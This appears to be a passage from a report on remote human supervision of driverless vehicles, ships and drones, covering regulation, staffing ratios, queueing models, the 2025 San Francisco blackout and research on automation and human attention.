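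Each side is right about some requests. When an agent suggests a path and the car waits for a cyclist, as in the video, the car is clearly driving. In Austin, though, the car acted on the agent's wrong answer about the school bus, and identifying a bus's signals is part of driving. The Level 2 label fits less well, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over, and a Waymo agent can do neither.

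The word matters because it could decide which license the person needs, which country's rules apply, and who is accountable for a mistake. Markey's inquiry found that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use staff overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a Philippine driver's license. Markey's office considers that license no substitute for an American one, while McNamara wrote that these agents train on the road rules of the places they serve. The agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident was in Michigan, so the incident does not help settle that disagreement.

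Markey's office noted that no federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States. But some regulators have begun to treat remote assistants as part of the vehicle's operation. Nuro wrote that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the company's remote assistants in the state and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

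### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor, a new legal role that only a human can fill. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and authorize maneuvers but does not have to watch it continuously.

If a delivery van blocks a lane and an autonomous vehicle can only get past by crossing a solid white line, the vehicle may not break the traffic rule on its own. It must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a way to continue, and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the maneuver. The supervisor may also specify a maneuver, but the vehicle must check it and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

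The supervisor's other duties under the act include deactivating the driving system as soon as the vehicle signals the need, assessing the vehicle's reports about its own condition, and contacting the passengers when the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. German law treats remote driving as a different activity, with its own regulation that took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial.

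This arrangement answers some of Koopman's concerns but does not settle whether an assistant is driving. The law gives duties to a particular person and divides authority clearly. The vehicle can depart from the traffic rules only if the human decides it should, and the human cannot force it into a maneuver that its system classifies as dangerous. American companies have mostly designed their systems in a similar way, but as company policy.

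### The control room of an unattended metro

Metros have run without drivers for decades. In unattended train operation, the highest of the four grades of automation, no staff have to be on the train. One grade below, as on London's Docklands Light Railway, an attendant travels on each train and can take over driving.

On an unattended line, controllers typically see every train's position on a diagram, along with camera images and alarms from trains and stations. They can hold trains at platforms, change the service, cut the traction power and speak to passengers. A separate train protection system keeps the trains apart and rejects a route that conflicts with another train's. A robotaxi can also reject a human instruction, but the check is simpler on a metro because the system compares the instruction with known train positions on a closed track, whereas the car has to interpret a street.

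The control room for Copenhagen's first two metro lines, M1 and M2, has usually had four people on shift. Two watch the train control system, one looks after passenger information, and one is responsible for supporting systems such as the power supply. A repair crew is available to go out to faults. These four people don't cover the newer lines, M3 and M4, which have their own control center.

Those four people could not run the lines alone. Stewards move around the stations and trains, checking tickets, helping passengers and assisting in emergencies. If a train stops between stations and the controllers cannot restart it, somebody has to go to it, open a control panel and drive it by hand. Stewards also find out why a door will not close. Waymo similarly divides work between remote agents and roadside crews, but metro stewards work among the passengers all day and can often reach a problem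 on foot or by the next train.

### A ship's master on land

The main text for ships is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. It has applied to cargo ships since July 1, 2026, but it is non-mandatory, so its provisions are recommendations to governments and companies. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the plan to adopt a binding version by July 1, 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032.

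The 2032 date may slip. Several delegations thought it unrealistic and proposed 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), and the working group called it ambitious. Governments first want experience with the voluntary code, and they don't have much yet. Japan's current trials, for example, involve four ships and two remote centers.

A remote operations center is a place away from a ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The remote operators on duty there may keep the watch that officers would otherwise keep on the bridge or in the engine room. They may also share the watch with a crew on board, provided that everyone knows who has authority over what.

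Every ship, however automated, should also have a human master who is responsible for it at all times. The master may be on board or at the center, but should be on board if anyone else is. A company that sends technicians to repair an engine during a voyage would therefore have to send a master with them or transfer command to a master already on board.

This rule is hard to reconcile with the code's chapter on search and rescue. A ship with no one on board may have to pick up people in distress, who under that chapter should be able to communicate with a remote center from the ship. Read literally, the manning rule would require a master on board once the ship picked up a survivor. Governments will probably have to clarify this before the code becomes binding.

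Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for the ship at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command, as does an operator taking over a watch. Two locations should never be able to control the ship at once, and displays at the center and on board should show which one has control.

The code specifies what remote operators need to know in some detail:

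- whether the connection to the ship is working;
- which systems they can control, and from where;
- whether the ship or the center has left its operational envelope, meaning the conditions and limits in which the ship can operate safely;
- what condition the equipment is in, and which alarm is most urgent.

The ship's navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change one without the master's approval. If conditions call for deviating from the plan, the system should alert the master. It may still act by itself to avoid a collision, if it is approved to do so.

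People have much more power to intervene on an autonomous ship than in a robotaxi. Operators should always be able and prepared to take over the automated functions, using an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. The code's override provisions don't include a general rule allowing the ship to reject a command that its software classifies as unsafe. This makes some sense, because a ship's master has long had the final say at sea, and most ships move slowly enough for a qualified officer to assess a situation. But without such a rule, a wrong order from land could do more harm.

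Security is the clearest exception. If intruders compromise a center, a separate mechanism should cut off its communications and control. The ship should then pass to another control location or enter a fallback state, the maritime counterpart of a minimal risk condition. It should also enter a fallback state if it loses the connection to land. A ship cannot pull over, so the right state depends on where it is. Holding position might be safe in open water but not in a narrow channel with a strong current.

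The code sets no maximum number of ships for a center. Each ship has a document stating the minimum safe crew, and the center needs a separate one for every ship it operates. A center with more than one ship also needs an overall plan, which the national authorities that issue those documents must approve. Adding even a second ship may require them to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

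The rule of one master per ship also leaves open how many ships one master may command. When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master with two ships could not do that for both at once. The committee considered separate provisions on delegating the master's duties and decided it did not need them yet, so the question of delegation will return as centers grow. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* points out that the code leaves legal liability aside and concentrates on who is responsible for operating the ship.

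### Drones and the flight coordinator

American rules generally require a pilot to keep a drone in sight, and companies that fly drones farther need a waiver or an exemption. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a standard way to authorize flights beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108. It would cover uses such as package delivery, farming and surveying, at or below 400 feet, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load.

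The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that drone operators with a certificate would have to fill. Riskier operations, with larger fleets or heavier or faster aircraft, would need a certificate, while smaller operations would need only a permit. The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and proper staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, but both would have to pass a government security check.

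A flight coordinator's role would therefore fall somewhere between those of a robotaxi agent and a ship's watch officer. Like the officer, the coordinator would oversee the operation without waiting for a request from the drone, but would not normally steer it around other traffic. Onboard equipment would detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft, and FAA-approved automated data services could help keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. The operator would also need a procedure for a lost connection, when the coordinator can no longer intervene.

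Under the proposal, the FAA would evaluate case by case any plan to fly several drones at once, rather than set one limit on aircraft per coordinator for all operators. It could then treat five drones over empty farmland differently from five over a suburb, but an operator could not work out in advance how many coordinators to hire. Operators would also have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight, so an investigator could at least see who was on duty and how many other aircraft that person had.

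None of this was in force in early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3 that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final rule since July 10. The legal deadline for issuing it was December 7. The proposed provision most relevant to a coordinator's work, also among the most disputed, would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on that provision and on the broadcasting equipment in January 2026. If the final rule requires drones to avoid aircraft that broadcast nothing, operators will need better sensors on the drones or more help from the people watching them.

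## How many people must be on duty?

According to Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty for about 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per agent. But a staffing ratio is the number of machines in service per supervisor on duty at a given moment, so it excludes cars that are charging or in the workshop. Waymo also reported that its cars drove over four million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles an hour. If cars in service average 16 mph, which is an assumption, about 1,500 are on the road at an average moment, or 21 per agent. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 are available for routine questions.

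Both totals come from McNamara's letter to Senator Markey, which also lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information Waymo would not publish. The public therefore has a worldwide average but no figure for a single city on a busy evening. The average is also dated, since Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

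### The people outside the ratio

Remote agents are a small part of the staff who support each car. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) described several groups besides the depot workers and roadside crews. A Rider Support team contacts passengers when a trip stops unexpectedly. Incident managers are on duty at all hours to coordinate the response to a crisis and can call on more than 100 specialists. Dispatchers answer a hotline for police and firefighters.

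Some of the work falls to people the company does not employ. When a stalled car blocks a fire engine, the firefighters may have to move it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, his response to the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, that first responders in cities like San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing automated vehicles. A company can report a better staffing ratio by leaving more of this work to them.

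### From seats to employees

The number of people on duty is much smaller than the number of employees needed. A week has 168 hours. Someone with a 40-hour contract who spends 15% of it on leave, sickness and training works 34 hours, so keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 / 34 = 4.9 people, or about five. On that basis, Waymo's 70 seats would take roughly 350 employees.

The number of people needed to cover one seat around the clock depends on the shift pattern. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week, for an average of 42 hours. Four people therefore cover exactly the 168 hours in a week, provided that nobody is ill and someone else covers the breaks. Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift and may work at most five days in a row. May Mobility's agents take ten minutes off for every 75 worked, plus lunch,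 which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work per shift. Five such shifts come to less than 35 hours, so round-the-clock cover would take five people per seat, before allowing for leave. May Mobility doesn't need that many, because its listed shifts run only from 7:45 a.m. to 6 p.m.

Overlapping shifts also increase the number of paid hours. McNamara gave 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as examples of Waymo shifts. These three nine-hour shifts total 27 hours for each 24-hour day. The company can use the extra three hours for handovers or to have more staff on duty at those times.

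### Fan-out

Robotics researchers began to ask in the early 2000s how many robots one person could operate. Their simplest answer, known as fan-out, uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 10 / 2 + 1 = 6. The "+ 1" is the robot receiving attention while the other five run alone. The operator then spends two minutes on each of those five and gets back to the first just as its ten minutes expire.

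The formula is useful for showing what to improve. Doubling the time a robot can run alone, or halving the time each intervention takes, nearly doubles the number one person can handle. As a guide to staffing it has several well-known flaws:

- It uses averages, as if the robots took turns. Real requests bunch together, and some have to wait. Later versions of the formula add waiting time to the interaction time, which lowers the result.
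- The operator needs time to understand each new scene, and measurements on a familiar robot may miss this.
- Neglect time depends on the surroundings. A car that runs alone for hours on a clear day may need help every few minutes during a blackout.
- The answer is a ceiling at which the operator is busy every second, with no slack for a mistake or a glass of water.

The first flaw matters most on an ordinary day. The third can stop a whole fleet, because a blackout affects every car in the area at once.

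### A queueing model

Queueing theory accounts for the bunching of requests. The standard model for a pool of staff dates from the early telephone exchanges and is named after the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang. It applies when requests arrive randomly and independently, answering times vary around a known average, and any free staff member can take the next request.

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 vehicles, each vehicle sends a request for help once every two hours. Eight agents are on duty, and an agent takes 45 seconds on average to answer a request. A vehicle stops when it sends a request and doesn't move until it gets an answer.

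1. The fleet sends 800 / 2 = 400 requests an hour.
2. One agent can answer 3,600 / 45 = 80 an hour, so eight can answer 640.
3. The load is 400 / 80 = 5, meaning enough work to keep five agents constantly busy. Spread over eight, it keeps each of them busy 62.5% of the time.
4. A request has to wait if it arrives when all eight are busy. Erlang's formula gives the chance of this as B / (A + B). A is the sum of 5^k / k! for every k from 0 to 7, which is 128.6. B is 5^8 / 8! × 8 / (8 − 5), which is 25.8. The chance is therefore 25.8 / 154.5, or 17%.
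5. The mean wait is that chance times the answering time, divided by the spare agents: 0.167 × 45 / (8 − 5) = 2.5 seconds.

The 2.5 seconds is an average over all requests, most of which do not wait. The rest wait 15 seconds on average for an agent.

Fan-out for the same fleet is 7,200 / 45 + 1 = 161 vehicles per agent. By that measure the fleet needs five agents, but five would have no spare time to clear a backlog. The table shows how quickly adding a few more people helps.

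| Agents on duty | Time each is busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 26 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 7 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 2.5 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 0.3 seconds |

Large pools also do better than small ones at the same ratio. Eight agents for 800 cars is one per 100. A company with one agent for 100 identical cars has the same ratio, but its cars would wait 75 seconds on average because nobody else can answer while the agent is busy. Waymo splits its own pool into smaller ones by certifying agents for particular types of request.

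Now suppose something makes the cars send requests ten times as often, so that each moving car sends one every 12 minutes. If all 800 kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour, but the eight agents can still answer only 640. Erlang's waiting formula no longer applies, because the queue has no stable length while requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them. Stopped cars send no new requests, which eventually limits the queue.

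1. Each moving car sends five requests an hour.
2. The fleet settles when the moving cars send no more than the agents can answer, which happens at 640 / 5 = 128 moving cars.
3. The other 672 cars are stuck. That is 84% of the fleet.
4. The agents release 640 cars an hour, so a car waits 672 / 640 = 1.05 hours, or about 63 minutes. It then drives for 12 minutes on average before it has to ask again.

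The fleet reaches that state quickly. If nearly every car is moving at the start, more than half are stuck after 12 minutes and about three quarters after half an hour. Keeping every car moving would take 50 agents, and the company could hardly find and log in more than 40 extra people in that time.

A much smaller rise than tenfold would also cause the collapse. Eight agents can keep up with 1.6 times the normal number of requests, and beyond that the backlog grows. On most days nobody would notice how close that limit is. A company in this position does better to take cars off the road. If it parked all but 100 of them somewhere safe, those 100 would send 500 requests an hour, which eight agents can answer.

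Waymo's cars normally resolve most requests before an agent replies, unlike the invented cars. At San Francisco's dark traffic signals, however, they behaved more like the invented ones.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo told the commission that the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

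The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 p.m. confirmation requests were well above normal and answers were taking longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up parking its cars or calling them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

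This sequence fits the queueing model. Signals were dark all afternoon, but the serious delays began only once there were more requests than the agents could handle. Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how many agents were on duty that evening, so nobody outside the company can check how far over capacity it was. Smith, writing within days, had listed other possible explanations, including that the cars lost wireless service or rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's first account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, instead described a concentrated spike in requests and a backlog.

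Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, which the commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these events, the car ended up driving on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders retrieved the car by hand.

San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote in its account of a city hearing on the blackout that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" at intersections or in traffic lanes. This cannot be right, because only 829 were in the area. The figure is almost certainly the number of stops, not vehicles. Each vehicle stopped about twice on average, although some probably stopped many times and others not at all. SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's filing, since 63 is just under 4% of the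 1,593 stops.

Waymo says some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion, difficult merges, stationary vehicles ahead or erratic human drivers. It also argues that nobody can be sure a car really needed help without an expert review of each stop. Both points suggest that 1,593 overstates the signal problem. But the count doesn't measure duration, so a three-minute stop counts the same as one that blocks a lane for an hour. At the hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

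SFCTA reported that at least three of the stopped Waymo vehicles directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo and once waited almost an hour for a response. Waymo attributed the slow answers on its first responder hotline to the same surge in requests.

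The simple queueing model leaves out robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which Smith had seen in images. If ten cars stand in a line and the agents answer the tenth one first, no car can move. Smith has observed weak systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests across the industry, and he argues that they can cause longer delays than the staff shortage. The order in which agents take requests can therefore matter as much as the number of agents, at least in a jam.

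#### Waymo's remedies

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests sets off an internal alert, which should let staff act well before the 55th minute. Waymo told the hearing that it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

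Most of these measures reduce or reorder the work without adding people. That choice is consistent with the model, in which no affordable number of spare agents would cover a tenfold surge. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and said it had not yet adapted them to its current scale. It had not discovered the problem through the outside audit of its remote assistance earlier that year.

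The drawback is that fewer people look at difficult intersections. Confirmation checks exist because the software may be wrong, and Waymo has not published how often agents answered "no" at a dark signal. If they almost never did, dropping most of the checks removes little protection. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is some evidence that they can cross without an agent's help, but the total includes crossings that an agent approved.

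### Two stoppages in 2026

Having more remote agents on duty would probably have helped little during the largest fleet stoppage of 2026. On the evening of March 31, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported a traffic police officer's estimate that 100 or more cars had stopped. Some stalled on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

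FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out. In this case the company had an agent to answer the call but no staff nearby to move the car.

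Police called the stoppage a system failure and reported no injuries. The ifeng column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) blamed a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, after which the cars entered their minimal risk condition by stopping where they were. It also described several rear-end collisions. Baidu had not published the cause by early September. If the connection did fail, one remote agent per car would not have prevented the stoppage, and clearing the cars depended on how many people could reach them in person. For example, 20 crews that each needed half an hour per car would take two and a half hours to clear 100 cars.

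The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (Bloomberg, 2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorizations had resumed by July 23. Apollo Go's cars returned to some outlying parts of Wuhan in August.

San Francisco had a smaller stoppage on July 4, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio after the fireworks. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car with a flat battery needs a tow even if a remote agent can suggest a path. Unlike the blackout, the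 fireworks were scheduled, so Waymo could have planned for fewer cars in the area or more tow trucks.

### Should the law fix a ratio?

China has tried a fixed ratio. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) called for trained safety staff aboard most autonomous passenger and freight vehicles but allowed remote staff for driverless taxis, provided there was at least one remote safety operator for every three taxis. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* attributes the rule to concern about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, and reports that China has since loosened it.

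The best argument for a legal minimum is that the company saves the wages while other people bear the delays. An operator that staffs for an average day will have short queues nearly all year, but on an exceptional day an ambulance can get stuck at no expense to the operator. A ratio of agents to vehicles is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can count the agents on duty. That matters when companies keep their intervention rates secret, as all seven did in their replies to Senator Edward J. Markey. His office concluded that policymakers should make remote assistance meet clear safety benchmarks before these companies expand further, but it did not propose a number of vehicles per agent.

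A fixed ratio of agents to cars doesn't account for how often the cars need help or how long agents take to give it. In the invented example, one agent per 100 cars meant a wait of 2.5 seconds in a large fleet and 75 seconds in a small one. A ratio strict enough for the small fleet would overstaff the large one, and any ratio goes out of date as the software improves.

China's old rule would have been very expensive at Waymo's scale. A fleet with 3,000 vehicles in service would need 1,000 people on duty and about 5,000 on the payroll. In the invented fleet, 267 agents would share the work of five and be busy about 2% of the time. They could easily handle a tenfold surge, but they would be idle for nearly the whole shift, which would make it hard to stay attentive.

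Companies also object to fixed response times. The California commission asked whether it should set a standard for how quickly a passenger reaches customer support. Waymo opposed one, arguing that staffing and response times change as a fleet grows and its cars can handle more by themselves. It proposed that each company instead describe its expected times in its safety plan. Waymo's argument is a good one against a fixed number of staff but a weak one against a limit on waiting, since a company whose cars need less help would find such a limit easier to meet.

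Suppose a regulator required that 99% of requests reach an agent within 30 seconds. The hypothetical fleet of 800 cars would need nine agents, or one per 89 cars, and the company with 100 cars would need three, or one per 33. Each company would have the number of agents its own cars require, and could reduce that number by improving its software. The regulator would need companies to report waiting times honestly, which is harder to check than the number of agents on duty, and the companies would have to disclose some of what they now insist on keeping secret.

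A waiting limit for normal days does not cover a blackout, so an operator also needs a plan to withdraw cars before the queue becomes unmanageable. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if needed, brings in more of them, shifts work between centers or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that involves local officials and allows for lost communications and for overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. A regulator could require an operator to show in a drill that it can clear its cars from a district within a set time.

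How a car behaves while it waits affects staffing more than any of this. Smith wants SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, and says a vehicle that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. If every car could get out of the way before waiting, a long queue would delay passengers but block few fire engines.

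China is moving in this direction. A mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles should take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶汽车迎来安全新标尺* (2026). ifeng reported that the draft sent for approval in June required a car to control itself sensibly with its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A fixed ratio made more sense in 2023, when regulators had little evidence of how often driverless taxis would need help. Companies now have that evidence, and regulators would do better to require it from them than to guess at a ratio.

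## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes in time?

A company can have plenty of people on duty and still have nobody who notices a mistake in time to stop it. Engineers met this problem in process plants and cockpits decades before robotaxis existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of it, and researchers still argue about how far that account holds.

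### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are then left with the hardest cases, because they keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate and have to take over when the automatic equipment fails.

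Supervisors who rarely take manual control also lose the skill they need when they have to step in. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has watched an automated plant for years may handle it like a beginner. If the readings then swing about, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong. Simulator practice helps, and the section on qualifications covers it.

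Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automatic equipment has no such time. A Waymo remote agent also has no time to prepare before each request, but the scene is easier to interpret, since most adults can understand a street at a glance and few can do so with a chemical plant.

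The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so an operator cannot check each decision as it happens. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgment was too weak to make the decisions, it is not obvious that it is good enough to approve them.

Bainbridge's last irony is that a plant which almost never needs its operators to step in may have to spend the most on training them, because they don't get the practice that frequent alarms would give.

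### Attention and over-reliance

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's 1940s research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that, their performance barely changed.

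Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three quarters of the signals at the end, so Bainbridge's word for longer watches, "impossible", is too strong. But that would be a poor rate for a person who is supposed to stop a car from hitting someone. It is also hard to force people to pay attention. Some plants require operators to log readings by hand, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

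Trust in the equipment makes people even less watchful. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues put 24 people in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and missed some of the faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell, they caught about four fifths. In a second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they were good at catching the faults whether or not the system's reliability varied.

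The second result matters for staffing because it suggests that people neglect a reliable machine mainly when other work competes for their attention. Employers create that competition when they give a supervisor more vehicles or extra duties.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows the automation's wrong advice. They found that experts and novices make both kinds of error, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent either.

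People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Drivers of partly automated cars, who must watch the road while the car steers, are the largest group of people doing this kind of supervision. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, reported that drivers become less aware of the situation if they do other things while the automation is on. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) reported that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. They also cited studies in which drivers glanced away from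 the road much more often. These drivers sit in the car and can feel it move, so the findings are only a rough guide to people who supervise several vehicles from a desk.

The best-known failure of this kind is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which the section on accidents covers.

### More automation and harder recoveries

One pattern in these studies is that more automation improves performance in routine operation but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defended the idea against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had earlier worked on the meta-analysis behind it.

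That 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a correlation. The correlation is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
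|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, not how many seconds or errors a takeover added. The workload and awareness results are less certain than the result in the first row because individual experiments found opposite effects.

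The trade-off was much sharper in experiments where the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90, although that average appears to rest on just two of them. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommended leaving them some of those choices wherever they must be able to take over well. A driverless car makes nearly all of its own choices, so suddenly handing control to a person would probably be a very poor backup.

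Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning therefore tested the idea on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. They did not find the trade-off. Wickens and the others replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Replying to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can predict performance in a reasonably complex system from experiments like those 18, and preferred to draw design principles from complex settings.

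The studies may disagree partly because their participants differed. A student who learned a task that morning has little knowledge to draw on when the automation stops, while a reactor operator has years of knowledge about the plant. Operators in a simulator also expect trouble, which makes them more alert than they would be on an uneventful night shift. Robotaxi agents are probably between the students and the reactor operators, since many are experienced drivers but none has spent years recovering driverless cars.

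### Where the seconds go

An intervention has five parts: noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, transmitting the picture and the command, and acting on the command. Suppose a supervisor is watching live video from a car that is moving at 35 mph, or 51 feet a second, toward an obstacle that its software has missed. The times below are invented but reasonable for an attentive person:

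1. Noticing takes 1 second, or 51 feet.
2. Understanding takes 1.5 seconds, or 77 feet.
3. Deciding takes 0.5 seconds, or 26 feet.
4. Transmitting takes 0.3 seconds for both directions together, or 15 feet.
5. Acting takes 0.2 seconds, or 10 feet, before the brakes begin to bite.

The car travels about 180 feet in those 3.5 seconds and then needs more distance to stop. Transmission accounts for less than a tenth of that time. Moving the supervisor to a center with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way would add another 10 feet, while a supervisor who looked away for two seconds would add more than 100. A supervisor who was waiting for requests instead of watching would not notice the obstacle.

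The collision with a child in Santa Monica shows the same limit. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph, or 25 feet a second, and according to the NTSB the remote agent became involved only after the impact. No agent who needs a few seconds to answer could have prevented such a collision, and McNamara told Senator Markey that remote assistance is not meant for real-time collision avoidance.

#### Communication delay

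The companies' answers to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey show how much the delay varies. The last column gives the distance a car travels during the delay at 35 mph.

| Company | One-way delay reported in 2026 | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst | 5–7 feet, 26 feet at worst |
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms from American centers and 250 ms from abroad | 8 feet and 13 feet |
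| Nuro | 200 ms | 10 feet |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car | 15 feet and 4 feet |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 17 feet |
| Aurora and Tesla | Gave neither an average nor a worst case | – |

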